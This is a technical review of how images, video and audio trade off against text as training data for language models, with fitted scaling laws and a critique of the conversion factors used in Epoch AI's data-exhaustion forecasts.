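The result is a measured exchange rate, the amount of text that a given amount of other data replaces for a stated test. Suppose the mixed model trains on $D$ text tokens and $M$ other tokens, and a text-only model of the same size needs $D'$ text tokens to reach the same loss. Then

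$$\text{exchange rate} = \frac{D' - D}{M}$$

If a model trained on 100 billion text tokens plus 50 billion image tokens performs as well as one trained on 110 billion text tokens alone, the rate is 10/50 = 0.2, so each image token was worth a fifth of a text token. A rate of zero means the images did not affect performance on the test, and a negative rate means they made it worse.

### Effective data transferred

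The method comes from work at OpenAI on English and computer code. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, trained models on English and then fine-tuned them on Python, a programming language. They also trained models of the same sizes on Python alone. The effective data transferred, $D_T$, is the extra Python that a Python-only model would have needed to match a model that started with English. When Python was scarce, the results fitted a simple formula:

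$$D_T = k \, D_F^{\alpha} \, N^{\beta}$$

Here $D_F$ is the number of characters of Python used for fine-tuning and $N$ is the number of parameters. For models that started with English, $k$ = 19,000, $\alpha$ = 0.18 and $\beta$ = 0.38. A model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python gets

$$D_T = 19{,}000 \times 300{,}000^{0.18} \times 40{,}000{,}000^{0.38} \approx 142 \text{ million characters}$$

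The English was therefore worth about 470 times as much Python as the model received. For the same example, the paper gives a factor of about 1,000, read from its chart, so the formula is only a rough guide here. The English collection had 24 billion characters, which gives an exchange rate of 0.006, meaning it took about 170 characters of English to replace one of Python.

This rate depends on the amount of Python, the pretraining mix and the size of the model. With ten times as much Python, the formula's multiplier falls from about 470 to 72. If half of the pretraining data is code in other programming languages, $D_T$ rises to about 546 million characters. When small models had plenty of Python, pretraining on English made them worse than models trained on Python alone, so the rate became negative.

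Other data may also be unable to replace all of the target data, however much of it there is. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) models the loss after fine-tuning as

$$L = \left(A p^{-\alpha} + G\right) f^{-\beta} + E$$

where $p$ is the amount of pretraining data and $f$ the amount of fine-tuning data. With unlimited pretraining, the first term inside the brackets vanishes but $G$, the "transfer gap", remains. Only more of the target data can then reduce the loss. If the same holds between media, no quantity of video would fully substitute for the last part of the text.

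### Adding video or captioned images to text

Tong and colleagues ran the largest direct comparison of this kind. They trained one model on 520 billion text tokens, and others on the same amount of text plus about 520 billion tokens of other data. Each model had 2.3 billion parameters and used 1.5 billion of them for any one token. They then measured perplexity ($e$ raised to the loss in nats, where lower is better) on web pages the models had not seen.

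Adding raw video, without accompanying text, matched or slightly beat training on text alone. Adding captioned images gave the worst text results of the three mixtures. Adding video, captioned images and video labelled with actions together did slightly worse than text alone. On a second collection, of notes less similar to the training text, all three mixtures compared somewhat less well with text alone, but they ranked in the same order.

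Tong and colleagues attribute the harm to the captions' wording. Captions are short and unlike ordinary web pages, so training on them shifts the model away from the kind of prose used in the test. When the researchers compared three caption collections, the two that differed more from web text raised perplexity more. Raw video contains no text that could have this effect.

The video result shows that a model can learn from a lot of video without getting worse at text, but not that the video replaced any text. Adding video doubled the number of tokens processed, and so roughly doubled the compute, but the model predicted text about as well as it did without video. The video's exchange rate for text was therefore somewhere near zero on this test.

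"Near zero" is imprecise because a model already trained on 520 billion text tokens gains little from more text. With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, doubling the text would lower the loss by only about 0.04 nats, or perplexity by about 4%. A 1% drop in perplexity would be equivalent to about 96 billion extra text tokens, or 0.18 text tokens for each video token. A small change in perplexity could therefore correspond to a useful exchange rate if perplexity fell, or a negative one if it rose.

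*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) kept text fixed at 50 billion tokens and added between 12.5 and 200 billion tokens of captioned images. Language scores dropped as the image data increased, but only slightly, even with four times as much image data as text. The paper again attributes the drop to the captions' wording.

### Blanking out the images

An image-caption dataset adds both pictures and text, so experiments that add one can't show which of the two caused an effect. *More Than Seeing* separates them by training pairs of models on the same text, including the captions, in the same order. One model in each pair received the images, and the other received blank placeholders of the same length. The pairs covered six model sizes, from 71 million to 3 billion active parameters, with up to 250 billion text tokens and 75 billion tokens of images with text.

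On pure text, the two versions had almost the same loss, with the blank-image models differing by −0.095% to +0.128% and averaging −0.006%. On text that accompanied images, blanking the images raised the loss by 3.35% at the smallest compute budget and by 8.09% at the largest, which was 24 times the smallest. The benefit of seeing the images grew roughly as compute to the power 0.256, so ten times as much compute multiplied it by about 1.8.

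The images themselves therefore had an exchange rate close to zero for pure text, even as they became more useful for text about images. However, these models were trained only to predict text, and one also trained to predict the images might have learned more from them.

This result also helps explain one that seems more favourable, from a team with some of the same members. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, calculated how much compute a mixed model needs to match a text-only model's text loss. Adding 10, 20 or 30 image-text tokens per 100 text tokens raised the total compute needed by 4.7%, 9.8% or 16.9% respectively.

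Those increases are smaller than 10%, 20% and 30%, so the mixed models needed less compute for text training. The saving is 0.50, 0.46 and 0.37 units of text compute for each unit spent on image-text data. But the two papers describe the same amounts of data and the same range of model sizes, and blanking the images made no difference to results on pure text. The saving therefore probably comes from the text in the image-text documents, with little or no contribution from the images.

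### Exchange rates from fitted scaling laws

Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, estimated what they call "cross-modal exchange rates". They trained models of 189 million to 3.5 billion parameters, mostly using a 300-million-parameter version, and tested three kinds of data: plain text, web documents that mix text with images, and captioned images. In their formula, each token of one kind counts as some fraction or multiple of a token of the kind under test:

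| Test | Plain text token | Mixed-document token | Caption-data token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting plain text | 1 | 0.765 | 0.438 |
| Predicting mixed documents | 1.34 | 1 | – |
| Predicting captions | 0.013 | 0.18 | 1 |

Caption-data tokens include image patches as well as words. One of these tokens is worth almost half a text token when training a model to predict plain text, and about 77 text tokens when training it to predict caption data.

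The figures of 0.765 and 0.438 look like measured exchange rates, but they leave out a penalty. The full law has a separate term for the damage that image-text data does by shifting the model away from ordinary prose:

$$L_{\text{text}} = L_0 + A\,(D + wM)^{-\alpha} + \text{shift}$$

Here $w$ is the value from the table, and the shift grows with the share of image-text data. As an example, take 42 billion text tokens and mix in 10.5 billion image-text tokens from the start. Applying the paper's fitted constants for the 300-million-parameter model gives these results:

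| Effect on plain-text loss | Mixed documents | Captioned images |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from extra data (nats) | 0.0118 | 0.0073 |
| Penalty from the shift (nats) | 0.0074 | 0.0183 |
| Net change in loss (nats) | −0.0044 | +0.0110 |
| Equivalent change in text tokens | +2.7 billion | −5.7 billion |
| Exchange rate | 0.26 | −0.54 |

Once the penalty is included, captioned images have a negative rate despite their coefficient of 0.438. The net changes are only about three times the law's typical error on runs outside the fit, so their signs are more reliable than their sizes. Liew and colleagues warn that the fitted values depend on the data and tokenizer and may not transfer to other models.

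A month earlier, another team had arrived at a similar figure for captioned images. Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, ran 268 experiments with text, images and audio, using sparse models, which send each token through only part of the network. In their law, the amount of text that a model effectively learns from is

$$D_{\text{eff}} = D_{\text{text}} \times \exp\left(-0.558\,h_{\text{image}} + 0.146\,h_{\text{audio}}\right)$$

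where each $h$ is that medium's share of all training tokens (for data that the model sees only once). They give the example of adding 100 billion image tokens to a trillion text tokens, which cancels the effect of about 51 billion text tokens. That is a rate of about −0.5. A second term in the law makes the model behave as if it were about 4% smaller, which adds to the harm. The coefficient for audio is too unstable to distinguish from zero, so audio neither helped nor hurt the text.

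The agreement between −0.54 and −0.5 is partly luck, because the teams used different image tokens and training goals. Across all these experiments, though, the text that accompanies an image affects text loss more than the image itself does. Captions lower text performance, documents with longer text can raise it, and pictures or video without text hardly change it.

*Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (2026) identifies another problem with such studies. Several vary the share of paired image-text data by adding plain text, which also changes the total amount of data, so their results can't isolate the effect of pairing images with text.

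### Rates for visual tasks

Visual tests give very different exchange rates. Tong and colleagues trained models on 20 billion tokens of questions about images plus 80 billion tokens of either text, video or captioned images. Models trained on each of the three mixtures answered such questions better than a model trained on 100 billion tokens of the questions alone. On this test, a token of ordinary text was worth more than an extra token of the task's own data, probably because the question data is narrow and its last 80 billion tokens added little new information.

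Adding text to the training data improves performance on images more consistently than adding images improves performance on text. When *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* kept visual data at 50 billion tokens and added as many as 200 billion tokens of text, scores rose on every group of visual tests, especially on charts and questions requiring general knowledge.

The coefficient's sign can even differ between two tests on the same kind of data. Khandelwal and colleagues found that text interfered with learning from images overall, with a coefficient of −0.583. When they fitted the law separately to each skill, the coefficient was +0.400 for interpreting images and −0.716 for generating them.

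Some text tests also show a benefit that doesn't appear in average loss. Wu and colleagues gave their models written questions about mazes and maps, without pictures. Models that had also trained on images did better than text-only models, and the gap widened with model size, although average scores on 16 text tests stayed about the same. Average text loss may give very little weight to the few passages where spatial knowledge matters.

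A lower loss may not bring better skills either. In a 300-million-parameter model, Liew and colleagues lowered the loss on captions from 1.15 to 0.99 by leaving all the captioned images until the end of training. The model's score rose from 67.0% to 67.7% on one visual test but fell from 41.0% to 38.7% on another. Text loss also rose from 3.4 to 6.3, so the model may have become too poor at language to use what it had learned about images. A conversion factor based on caption loss would have counted an improvement that hardly appeared in the test scores.

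### Competition and synergy

Researchers disagree about whether different media help or hinder each other in one model. Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, found both. They ran over 250 experiments with seven kinds of data, including text, images, speech and code. When they trained a model on equal amounts of two kinds, they described its loss with a formula that has this form:

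$$L_{\text{mixed}} = \frac{L_1 + L_2}{2} - S + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

The first term is the average loss of two models, each trained on one kind of data. $S$ is the largest reduction in loss that training on both kinds can give. The last two terms measure competition between the kinds, which shrinks as the number of parameters $N$ and the total number of tokens $D$ grow. If $S$ is larger than the sum of these two terms, the mixed model has a lower loss than the average of the separate models, which the paper calls synergy. The point where $S$ equals that sum is the "competition barrier". The team fitted the constants separately for each pair.

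For speech and text, the formula predicted that crossing the barrier with the least compute would take a model of about 28 billion parameters trained on 45 billion tokens. The team trained a 30-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, and it crossed the barrier. The prediction succeeded, but for only one pair of media.

Synergy in this sense doesn't mean that speech replaced text. The formula averages the two losses, so if speech loss fell by 0.10 and text loss rose by 0.04, the average would still improve by 0.03. Measured on text loss alone, the exchange rate would be negative. The mixed model also gets as much speech as the speech-only model and as much text as the text-only model, so the comparison can show that one model is better than two, but not that a developer could use less text.

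Some of the disagreement with later work comes from model design. The 2023 experiments used the same parameters for every kind of token. Tong and colleagues gave text and images separate layers in part of the network, which improved results for both. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* also found that separate layers reduce competition, while shared attention, the part of the network that relates tokens to each other, encourages synergy. But separate layers don't remove the effect of the captions' wording, and the sparse models of Khandelwal and colleagues still showed clear interference between text and images. Competition therefore depends on the model and dataset as well as the media, so a rate measured with one design can't be assumed to apply to another.

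### How fast the need for visual data grows

Some experiments measure how many tokens a model needs rather than what a token replaces. For a compute budget $C$, they estimate the best number of parameters, $N \propto C^a$, and the best number of tokens, $D \propto C^b$, where $a + b = 1$. Tong and colleagues found $b$ = 0.53 for language and 0.63 for vision in dense models, which use the same parameters for every token of a given kind. With ten times the compute, the best amount of language data therefore grows 3.4-fold and the best amount of visual data 4.3-fold.

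The gap widens as models grow. Because $D \propto N^{b/a}$, language data grows as $N^{0.53/0.47} = N^{1.13}$ and visual data as $N^{0.63/0.37} = N^{1.70}$. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\frac{D_{\text{vision}}}{D_{\text{language}}} \propto N^{0.57}, \qquad 100^{0.57} \approx 14$$

Going from 1 billion to 100 billion parameters therefore multiplies the ratio of visual to language data by 14, and going from 1 billion to 1 trillion multiplies it by 51. These figures are relative to the ratio at 1 billion parameters, so they don't mean that a 100-billion-parameter model needs 14 visual tokens for every text token.

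The extrapolation is also sensitive to small errors. If each exponent were off by 0.01, the factor of 14 could be anywhere from 8 to 24. In sparse models, the exponents were closer together, at 0.59 for language and 0.64 for vision, and the same calculation gives a factor of about 5 at 100 billion active parameters.

Other teams don't find the same gap:

| Experiment | Type of model | Text | Images | Audio |
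|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues | dense | 0.53 | 0.63 | – |
| Tong and colleagues | sparse | 0.59 | 0.64 | – |
| Khandelwal and colleagues | sparse | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Wu and colleagues | sparse | about 0.35 | 0.31 to 0.38, with text | – |
| Yan and colleagues | dense, one token per pixel | – | 0.45 | – |

It is too early to treat a greater need for visual data as a general law, because the models differ in how they represent images and what they learn to predict, and the researchers count parameters differently. For audio, Khandelwal and colleagues list an earlier estimate of 0.58 from dense models, well above their own estimate of 0.38.

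### Needing more data and holding less per token

Even if images do need more tokens, each token doesn't necessarily hold less useful information. A model might need many tokens because most of them add little or because every one adds something new, and the exponent can't distinguish these cases. In the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, the best amount of data grows faster with compute when the loss falls slowly but steadily as data increases. Such a slow decline is also associated with high epiplexity, so a greater need for data can be a sign of rich content.

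The best number of tokens per parameter changes with the tokenizer even when the text stays the same, so it is also a poor measure of content.

Pixel-by-pixel models are the extreme case. For 32 by 32 pixel images, Yan and colleagues found that the best ratio was over 400 tokens per parameter, compared with about 20 for text. They put the general difference at 10 to 20 times. The difference is surely partly because a single pixel conveys so little.

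But the ratio also changes with the task and the resolution. Yan and colleagues projected the best models for a budget of $10^{24}$ operations. Multiplying their image counts by the pixels per image gives the last column:

| Task | Image size | Images | Parameters | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming objects | 32 × 32 | 4.1 billion | 39.6 billion | 106 |
| Naming objects | 64 × 64 | 0.5 billion | 80.7 billion | 25 |
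| Completing half a picture | 32 × 32 | 16.4 billion | 9.9 billion | 1,700 |
| Completing half a picture | 64 × 64 | 2.1 billion | 19.7 billion | 430 |

At either resolution, completing pictures takes about 16 or 17 times as many tokens per parameter as naming objects. Both tasks use the same pixels, so the difference can't come from how much information each pixel holds. Naming objects in the larger images takes about as many tokens per parameter as text does. The projections go far beyond the largest test, which used $3.5 \times 10^{20}$ operations, so the exact values are uncertain. Yan and colleagues conclude that compute will limit this approach long before the supply of images does.

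### Speech with and without text

Early results for speech were discouraging. *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (Cuervo and Marxer, 2024) found that when models learned language from recordings alone, their grasp of grammar and meaning improved with scale up to a thousand times more slowly than that of text models. If speech were worth that much less than text, even a vast archive of recordings would add little to a language model's training.

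That result is now mainly of historical interest, because developers rarely train large speech models without text. *Scaling Analysis of Interleaved Speech-Text Language Models* (2025), which studies models trained on both, describes the earlier setting as "textless". The result also measures how slowly a model learns language from sound alone, not what sound adds to a model already trained on text.

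*Quantifying the Generation Modality Gap in Speech-Text Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which using text as well as speech helped far more than adding 35,000 hours of speech. The test scored the speech that models generated using a form of perplexity, where lower is better. A speech-only model scored 182 when trained on 10,000 hours and 149 when trained on 45,000 hours with more training steps. A version that also used text scored 53 with 10,000 hours and 52 with the larger dataset.

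Khandelwal and colleagues used a different test and found the opposite sign. Text slightly interfered with learning from audio, with a coefficient of −0.102. Their audio loss measures how well the model predicts sound codes, which depend on the voice and background as well as the words. Text can help a model choose sensible words without helping it predict a speaker's tone. Images interfered with audio much more, with a coefficient of −0.795.

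### Repeated images and recordings

An exchange rate for new data overstates the value of data that the model has already seen. Khandelwal and colleagues measured this by training on the same 5 billion image or audio tokens up to five times. They describe the value of $r$ passes, in units of one fresh pass, as

$$\phi(r) = 1 + R^*\left(1 - e^{-(r-1)/R^*}\right)$$

with $R^*$ = 1.00 for images and 1.76 for audio. Four passes over the same images are then worth 1.95 fresh passes, and four over the same audio 2.4. Huang and colleagues estimated 3.0 to 3.9 for text. Part of the difference may come from the models, since sparse ones seem to tolerate repetition less well.

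Repeating data can still be worthwhile if a developer cares enough about the medium. Khandelwal and colleagues used their law to plan a training run of 15 trillion tokens that gives equal weight to text, images and audio. The developer has 15 trillion text tokens, 1 trillion image tokens and 0.5 trillion audio tokens. The law's best mix uses only 9.7 trillion of the text tokens, and makes 2.6 passes over the images and 5.3 over the audio. A developer who cared only about text loss would leave out the images, because the law gives them a negative exchange rate for text.

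## The conversion factors used in forecasts of data exhaustion

Forecasters of data exhaustion mostly chose their conversion factors before anyone had measured exchange rates for images at scale. The best-known factors come from Epoch AI, whose researchers led both versions of *Will we run out of data?*. Villalobos and colleagues avoided converting images into text in the 2022 version, but counted an image as about 30 text tokens in the June 2024 revision. Two months later, Epoch AI used 22 tokens per image in a broader report on whether AI training could keep growing until 2030. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, published in September 2025, gave no factor.

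| Publication | One image | One second of video | One second of audio | Resulting stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Villalobos and colleagues, 2022 | one image | one image | 2.5 words of speech | up to 23 trillion images |
| Villalobos and colleagues, 2024 | 30 tokens | 30 tokens stated, 10 implied | – | 300 trillion tokens of images, 1,350 trillion of video |
| Epoch AI, August 2024 | 22 tokens (range 2 to 290) | 22 tokens (range 2 to 290) | under 100 tokens | about 400 trillion tokens of images and video, 50 to 100 trillion of audio |
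| *AI in 2030* | – | – | – | "10x or more" the public stock |

### Images as a separate stock

In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues measured text in words and visual data in number of images, and projected each stock separately. They put the number of images on the internet at between 8.11 and 23 trillion, but their table also gives a median of 4.36 trillion, which is below that range. The lower end is probably a misprint for 0.811 trillion, because the geometric mean of the two ends would then be 4.3 trillion, almost exactly the median.

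They did need a conversion for video, and counted one second of YouTube footage as one image. They assumed that 10% to 50% of the hours had usable pictures, as opposed to a still background, for example. At the 500 hours of uploads per minute that they cite, this gives 95 to 473 billion images a year. The paper has 120 to 620 billion, which fits about 650 hours per minute. (A note in the paper suggests that the true rate could be as high as 800.)

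The conversion factor for speech was 150 words per minute, or 9,000 words per hour. An hour-long filmed lecture could add 3,600 images to the image stock and 9,000 words to the text stock.

Estimating a separate stock for each medium is easier to defend than converting them all to a common unit, but it doesn't show whether images would make up for a shortage of text. Villalobos and colleagues listed this among their paper's limitations. They wrote that if models trained on several media turned out to work better, the effective stock would combine all those media. They also warned that the number of tokens varies more between images than between texts, because images come in different resolutions.

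### Thirty tokens per image

The 2024 version asks whether other media could relieve the shortage, so it needs a common unit. As a low estimate, Villalobos and colleagues took three text tokens per image, based on the thumbnail experiment by Henighan and colleagues. As a high one, they noted that image encoders often use hundreds of tokens. They then took the geometric mean:

$$\sqrt{3 \times 300} = 30$$

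The paper gives the high end only as "hundreds", so 300 is used here because its geometric mean with 3 is exactly 30. Changing the high end doesn't change the result much. Using 196, the number of 16-pixel patches in a standard 224-pixel image, gives 24, and using Chameleon's 1,024 gives 55. The type of average matters more, since the ordinary mean of 3 and 300 is about 150.

The geometric mean here combines two numbers that measure different things. It would be a reasonable choice given a lower and an upper limit for the same quantity and only a vague idea of where the true value lies between them. However, the three tokens measure the information about a caption contained in a 32×32-pixel picture, while the hundreds are positions in a model's input. Neither number limits the useful content of a full-size image. A photographed page, for instance, can hold 1,000 tokens of text, well above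 the supposed upper limit.

The low estimate also depends heavily on the test. *Better Together* (2025) found that, for classifying pictures, one image was equivalent to roughly 1,800 to 3,200 words when the image and text encoders had been trained separately.

Villalobos and colleagues call their figures rough and say the representation with hundreds of tokens is probably quite redundant. They give 95% ranges for their text estimates but only single values for images and video.

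The paper estimates the stock of images by assuming that people had taken pictures at the current rate for ten years. Its total of 300 trillion tokens implies 10 trillion images at 30 tokens each, or 1 trillion images a year. But the paper describes the annual number as "a couple trillion", and 2 trillion a year would give 600 trillion tokens.

### A video total that fits 10 tokens per second

Villalobos and colleagues applied the same 30 tokens to video by treating each second as equal in value to a separate image. YouTube users upload 500 hours per minute, which comes to 0.946 trillion seconds per year, or 9.46 trillion over ten years. YouTube has 7% of internet traffic, so they assumed that it also has 7% of the world's online video. Recomputing the total from these inputs gives

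$$\frac{9.46 \text{ trillion} \times 30}{0.07} \approx 4{,}050 \text{ trillion tokens}$$

The table in the paper gives 1,350 trillion, exactly a third as much. The same calculation with 10 tokens per second produces that figure:

$$\frac{9.46 \text{ trillion} \times 10}{0.07} \approx 1{,}350 \text{ trillion tokens}$$

The paper's intermediate figure of 100 trillion tokens for YouTube alone also suggests a rate of about 10 tokens per second, which would give 95 trillion. A rate of 30 tokens per second would give 284 trillion.

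The number of seconds could also explain the gap, because 30 tokens per second and a third as many seconds would give the same total. However, the paper estimates that all the camera sensors made in 2020 could record $2 \times 10^{17}$ seconds in a year, and describes this as 1,000 times the current stock of online video. That implies a stock of about 200 trillion seconds. Ten years of uploads divided by 7% gives 135 trillion seconds, which is closer to that figure than 45 trillion, a third as many. The conversion factor is therefore the likelier source of the discrepancy, though the paper doesn't mention a rate of 10 tokens per second.

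The difference affects the conclusion Villalobos and colleagues drew, which was that including video would not significantly change their results because the stock of video was similar in size to the stock of text on the web. At 1,350 trillion tokens, video is 2.6 times their median for the indexed web. At 4,050 trillion, it is almost eight times that median and also exceeds their median of 3,100 trillion for the whole web, which includes text that search engines can't reach.

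They also argue that 30 tokens per second is an upper bound, because the useful information in video may be mostly in the spoken words. People speak at 100 to 160 words per minute, which they put at no more than 4 or 5 tokens per second. (At 0.8 words per token, it is 2.1 to 3.3.) But 30 is an upper bound only if the pictures add no more than about 25 tokens per second, which the speaking rate doesn't establish. A model could learn from video without any speech, such as a silent demonstration of how to tie a knot.

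### Scientific data converted by file size

The 2024 paper uses a third method for astronomy and genomics, which produce several million terabytes of compressed data a year. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this is about $10^{18}$ tokens "at face value". Their estimate matches the usual four bytes per text token if the total is about 4 million terabytes.

That is a thousand times the paper's estimates for text, images and video. The paper excludes this data because it is extremely redundant and noisy and may not help with language. But images and video are redundant and noisy too. A 2-megabyte photograph would count as 500,000 tokens by file size, compared with the 30 the paper assigns it.

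Epoch AI later estimated a much lower figure for biological data, tens of trillions of tokens after removing duplicates. At most 0.4% of the human genome varies between people, so most genetic data repeats what is already in the databases. The two estimates cover different collections, but the gap shows that a byte count is a poor measure of this kind of data.

### Twenty-two tokens and the codebook adjustment

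In August 2024, Epoch AI started from image tokenizers and adjusted their token counts for the size of the codebook:

$$n_{\text{text}} = n_{\text{image}} \times \frac{\log_2 V_{\text{image}}}{\log_2 V_{\text{text}}}$$

Here $n_{\text{image}}$ is the number of image tokens, $n_{\text{text}}$ is the equivalent number of text tokens, and each $V$ is the number of codes to choose from. Epoch assumed a text vocabulary of $2^{16}$ entries, or 16 bits per token, and gave TiTok's codebook as $2^{11}$ entries, or 11 bits. TiTok's 32 tokens therefore count as 32 × 11/16 = 22 text tokens. MAGVIT-v2's codebook is larger than the text vocabulary, at 18 bits per token, so its 256 tokens count as 256 × 18/16 = 288 text tokens, which Epoch rounds to 290.

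The final version of TiTok has $2^{12}$ codes, which would make the result 24. A note in the report describes TiTok's codebook as 70% smaller than a typical text vocabulary, but 2,048 codes are 97% fewer than 65,536. The 70% figure may come from the ratio of 11 bits to 16, which is 69%. Neither error changes the result much.

A more serious problem is that the formula compares the maximum number of bits that image and text tokens can hold, not the information they actually carry. The best English models of Limisiewicz and colleagues needed about 3.9 bits per token, around a quarter of the 16 that Epoch assumed. If TiTok's codes for an image carried their maximum of 384 bits, the image would equal 98 of those text tokens, more than four times Epoch's figure. The codes probably carry less, but the formula requires them to fall short of their maximum by the same proportion as text, and nobody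 has shown that they do.

TiTok's codes leave out fine detail that a model could learn from, so even an accurate count of their bits would not measure an image's value as training data.

### The range of 2 to 290

Epoch AI considered five pieces of evidence for the value of an image:

| Evidence | Text tokens per image | What the number measures | Image size (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henighan and colleagues | 2 to 4 | information shared with a caption | 32 × 32 |
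| TiTok | 22 | capacity of the codes | 256 × 256 |
| GPT-4o | 255 | what OpenAI charged | 512 × 512 |
| MAGVIT-v2 | 290 | capacity of the codes | not stated |
| Chameleon | 1,024 | positions in the model's sequence | 512 × 512 |

Epoch called Chameleon the most straightforward comparison but left it out of the range because the other evidence suggested lower values. The GPT-4o figure is weak evidence, since OpenAI bills the same image as 8,500 tokens on GPT-4o mini.

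The images also differ in size. A 512-by-512-pixel image has 256 times as many pixels as one of Henighan and colleagues' thumbnails, so part of the spread may reflect real differences in content. Epoch applies the full range to an average internet image without specifying its resolution.

Epoch takes its central value from the tokenizer that compresses images the most. It expects the number of tokens per image to fall as tokenizers improve, and argues that the number should eventually become roughly proportional to the information in the image. That would be true if better tokenizers removed only redundancy, but lossy ones like TiTok also discard content.

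Under this method, the estimated data stock in a forecast depends on the tokenizer. Ten trillion images come to 10,240 trillion tokens at Chameleon's rate of 1,024 tokens per image, but 220 trillion at 22 tokens per image. Switching from the first tokenizer to the second would shrink the estimate by 98%, even though the number of images would not change.

The value of 22 is close to 24, the geometric midpoint of the range. It also agrees well with the 30 in the June paper, but this isn't strong confirmation, because both estimates take their lower end from the same thumbnail experiment and the rest from tokenizer counts.

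### Speech rates and file sizes for video

Epoch AI used the same central value and range for a second of video. One of its two arguments was that typical speech conveys 2 to 10 words per second, or 2 to 13 tokens. Ten words per second is 600 per minute, four times a normal speaking rate, but the overestimate didn't affect the result because Epoch used only the lower end, 2 tokens.

The second argument compares file sizes. A typical high-resolution image takes up 2 megabytes and an hour of high-definition video about 1 gigabyte, which Epoch converts to 0.2 megabytes per second (the exact figure is 0.28). Epoch concludes that a second of video holds less information than ten images, but its figures suggest that a second holds far less than that, only a tenth to a seventh as much as one image. At 22 tokens per image, that would be 2 or 3 tokens per second, about the same as a transcript.

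Epoch used 22 tokens per second of video as its central guess and 290 as a "generous" upper bound. Using 3 instead of 22 would reduce its estimate of the video stock from 220 trillion tokens to 30 trillion.

File sizes are poor evidence because video services usually compress each frame more heavily than a camera compresses a photograph, so the comparison doesn't show that 22 is too high. But it is the only evidence Epoch offers about the pictures in video, and it suggests a much lower figure than the one Epoch chose.

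### Audio at under 100 tokens per second

For audio, Epoch AI noted that neural codecs can store good-quality sound in less than 1,500 bits per second. It concluded that this corresponds to fewer than 100 text tokens, which fits the 16 bits per token that it used for images:

$$\frac{1{,}500}{16} \approx 94$$

Epoch estimated that the internet has 500 billion to 1 trillion seconds of public audio that doesn't duplicate other data. At 94 tokens per second, that gives 47 to 94 trillion tokens, which Epoch rounded to 50 to 100 trillion.

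The codec's bitrate is also an upper bound, and it falls as codecs improve. Mimi's 1,100 bits per second would give 69 tokens per second, and WavTokenizer's 480 would give 30. A transcript has about 3 tokens per second, so counting only the words would reduce the stock to between 1.5 and 3 trillion tokens, even if all the audio were speech.

In a separate note about podcasts, Epoch multiplies 30 million podcasts by 10 minutes and the transcript rate of 3 tokens per second, and gets 2.7 billion tokens. The correct product is 54 billion, which is still tiny compared with the stock of text.

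The factors for audio and video are hard to reconcile. A second of a podcast counts as up to 94 tokens, while a second of a filmed interview, with both pictures and sound, counts as 22. Applying the highest audio rate to the soundtracks of Epoch's 10 trillion seconds of video would add 940 trillion tokens, nearly twice its estimate for text.

It excluded soundtracks from the audio stock because they probably overlap with the pictures. That is reasonable for the sound of a door closing on screen, but not for an interview, where the pictures show very little of what the speakers say.

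Epoch concluded that audio would probably not expand the data stock by a large factor. Both methods support this if soundtracks are excluded, since even the higher estimate of 94 trillion tokens is less than a fifth of the 500 trillion Epoch estimated for text.

### Doubling or tripling the stock

Epoch AI estimated that the internet has about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. At 22 tokens each, they come to

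$$(10 + 10) \text{ trillion} \times 22 = 440 \text{ trillion tokens}$$

The number of seconds of video is rounded from the total for YouTube, which had about 14 billion videos averaging 615 seconds each, or 8.6 trillion seconds. The unrounded total gives 410 trillion tokens, close to the report's "roughly 400T".

Adding 440 trillion to 500 trillion tokens of text gives 940 trillion, or 1.9 times the text alone. Audio raises this to about twice the text. Yet the report's summary describes multimodal data as "plausibly tripling" the data available for training. (It also gives the text stock as 500 trillion words, while the main report has 500 trillion tokens.)

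The tripling seems to come from another sentence in the report, which suggests that images and video might each contribute as much as text. At 22 tokens per image or second of video, each contributes 220 trillion tokens, less than half as much as text. To match text, each would need 50 tokens per image or second, which is well within Epoch's range but more than twice its central guess. The report's claim that this data would allow training runs ten times larger also fits a tripling, because compute grows with the square of the data under the usual formula.

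Epoch's total for images and video is also much lower than the one its researchers had published two months earlier:

| | June 2024 paper | August 2024 report |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 10 trillion | 10 trillion |
| Tokens per image | 30 | 22 |
| Seconds of video | 135 trillion | 10 trillion |
| Tokens per second of video | 10 implied, 30 stated | 22 |
| Total for images and video | 1,650 trillion, or 4,350 trillion at the stated rate | 440 trillion |

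Most of the gap comes from differing estimates of the number of seconds of video. The June paper divided YouTube's video by its 7% share of internet traffic, which multiplied the estimated stock by 14. The August report cites the same 7% as a sign that YouTube already has a large part of all online video, so the total is probably not much greater than YouTube's. YouTube's share of traffic isn't enough to determine its share of all online video, because traffic also depends on how often people watch each video.

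### The 20-quadrillion high case

Epoch AI estimated that developers could have 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion effective tokens by 2030, though its report elsewhere gives the range as 450 trillion to 23 quadrillion. Epoch calculated these 80% intervals by repeatedly drawing a value for each input from a range of plausible ones. It assumed a correlation of 0.7 between the stocks of text, images and video, so a draw with a lot of text usually has a lot of video too. This makes very high and very low totals more likely.

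To show how the total could get so high, Epoch worked through an example:

| Step | Assumption | Running total (quadrillion tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Text | high estimate for the indexed web | 2 |
| Images and video | 40 trillion images and seconds, at 100 tokens each | 6 |
| Growth | stock doubles by 2030 | 12 |
| Filtering | developers discard 80% as low quality | 2.4 |
| Repetition | models train on the rest 10 times | 24 |

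The result is 24 quadrillion tokens, which Epoch reports as about 20 quadrillion. Images and video make up two-thirds of the total, partly because the example counts each one as 100 tokens instead of 22. At 22 tokens each, the total would be 11.5 quadrillion.

The last two steps rely on evidence from text. The 80% figure is based on FineWeb, a text dataset whose developers discarded about 85% of the tokens. The right share for photographs could be very different.

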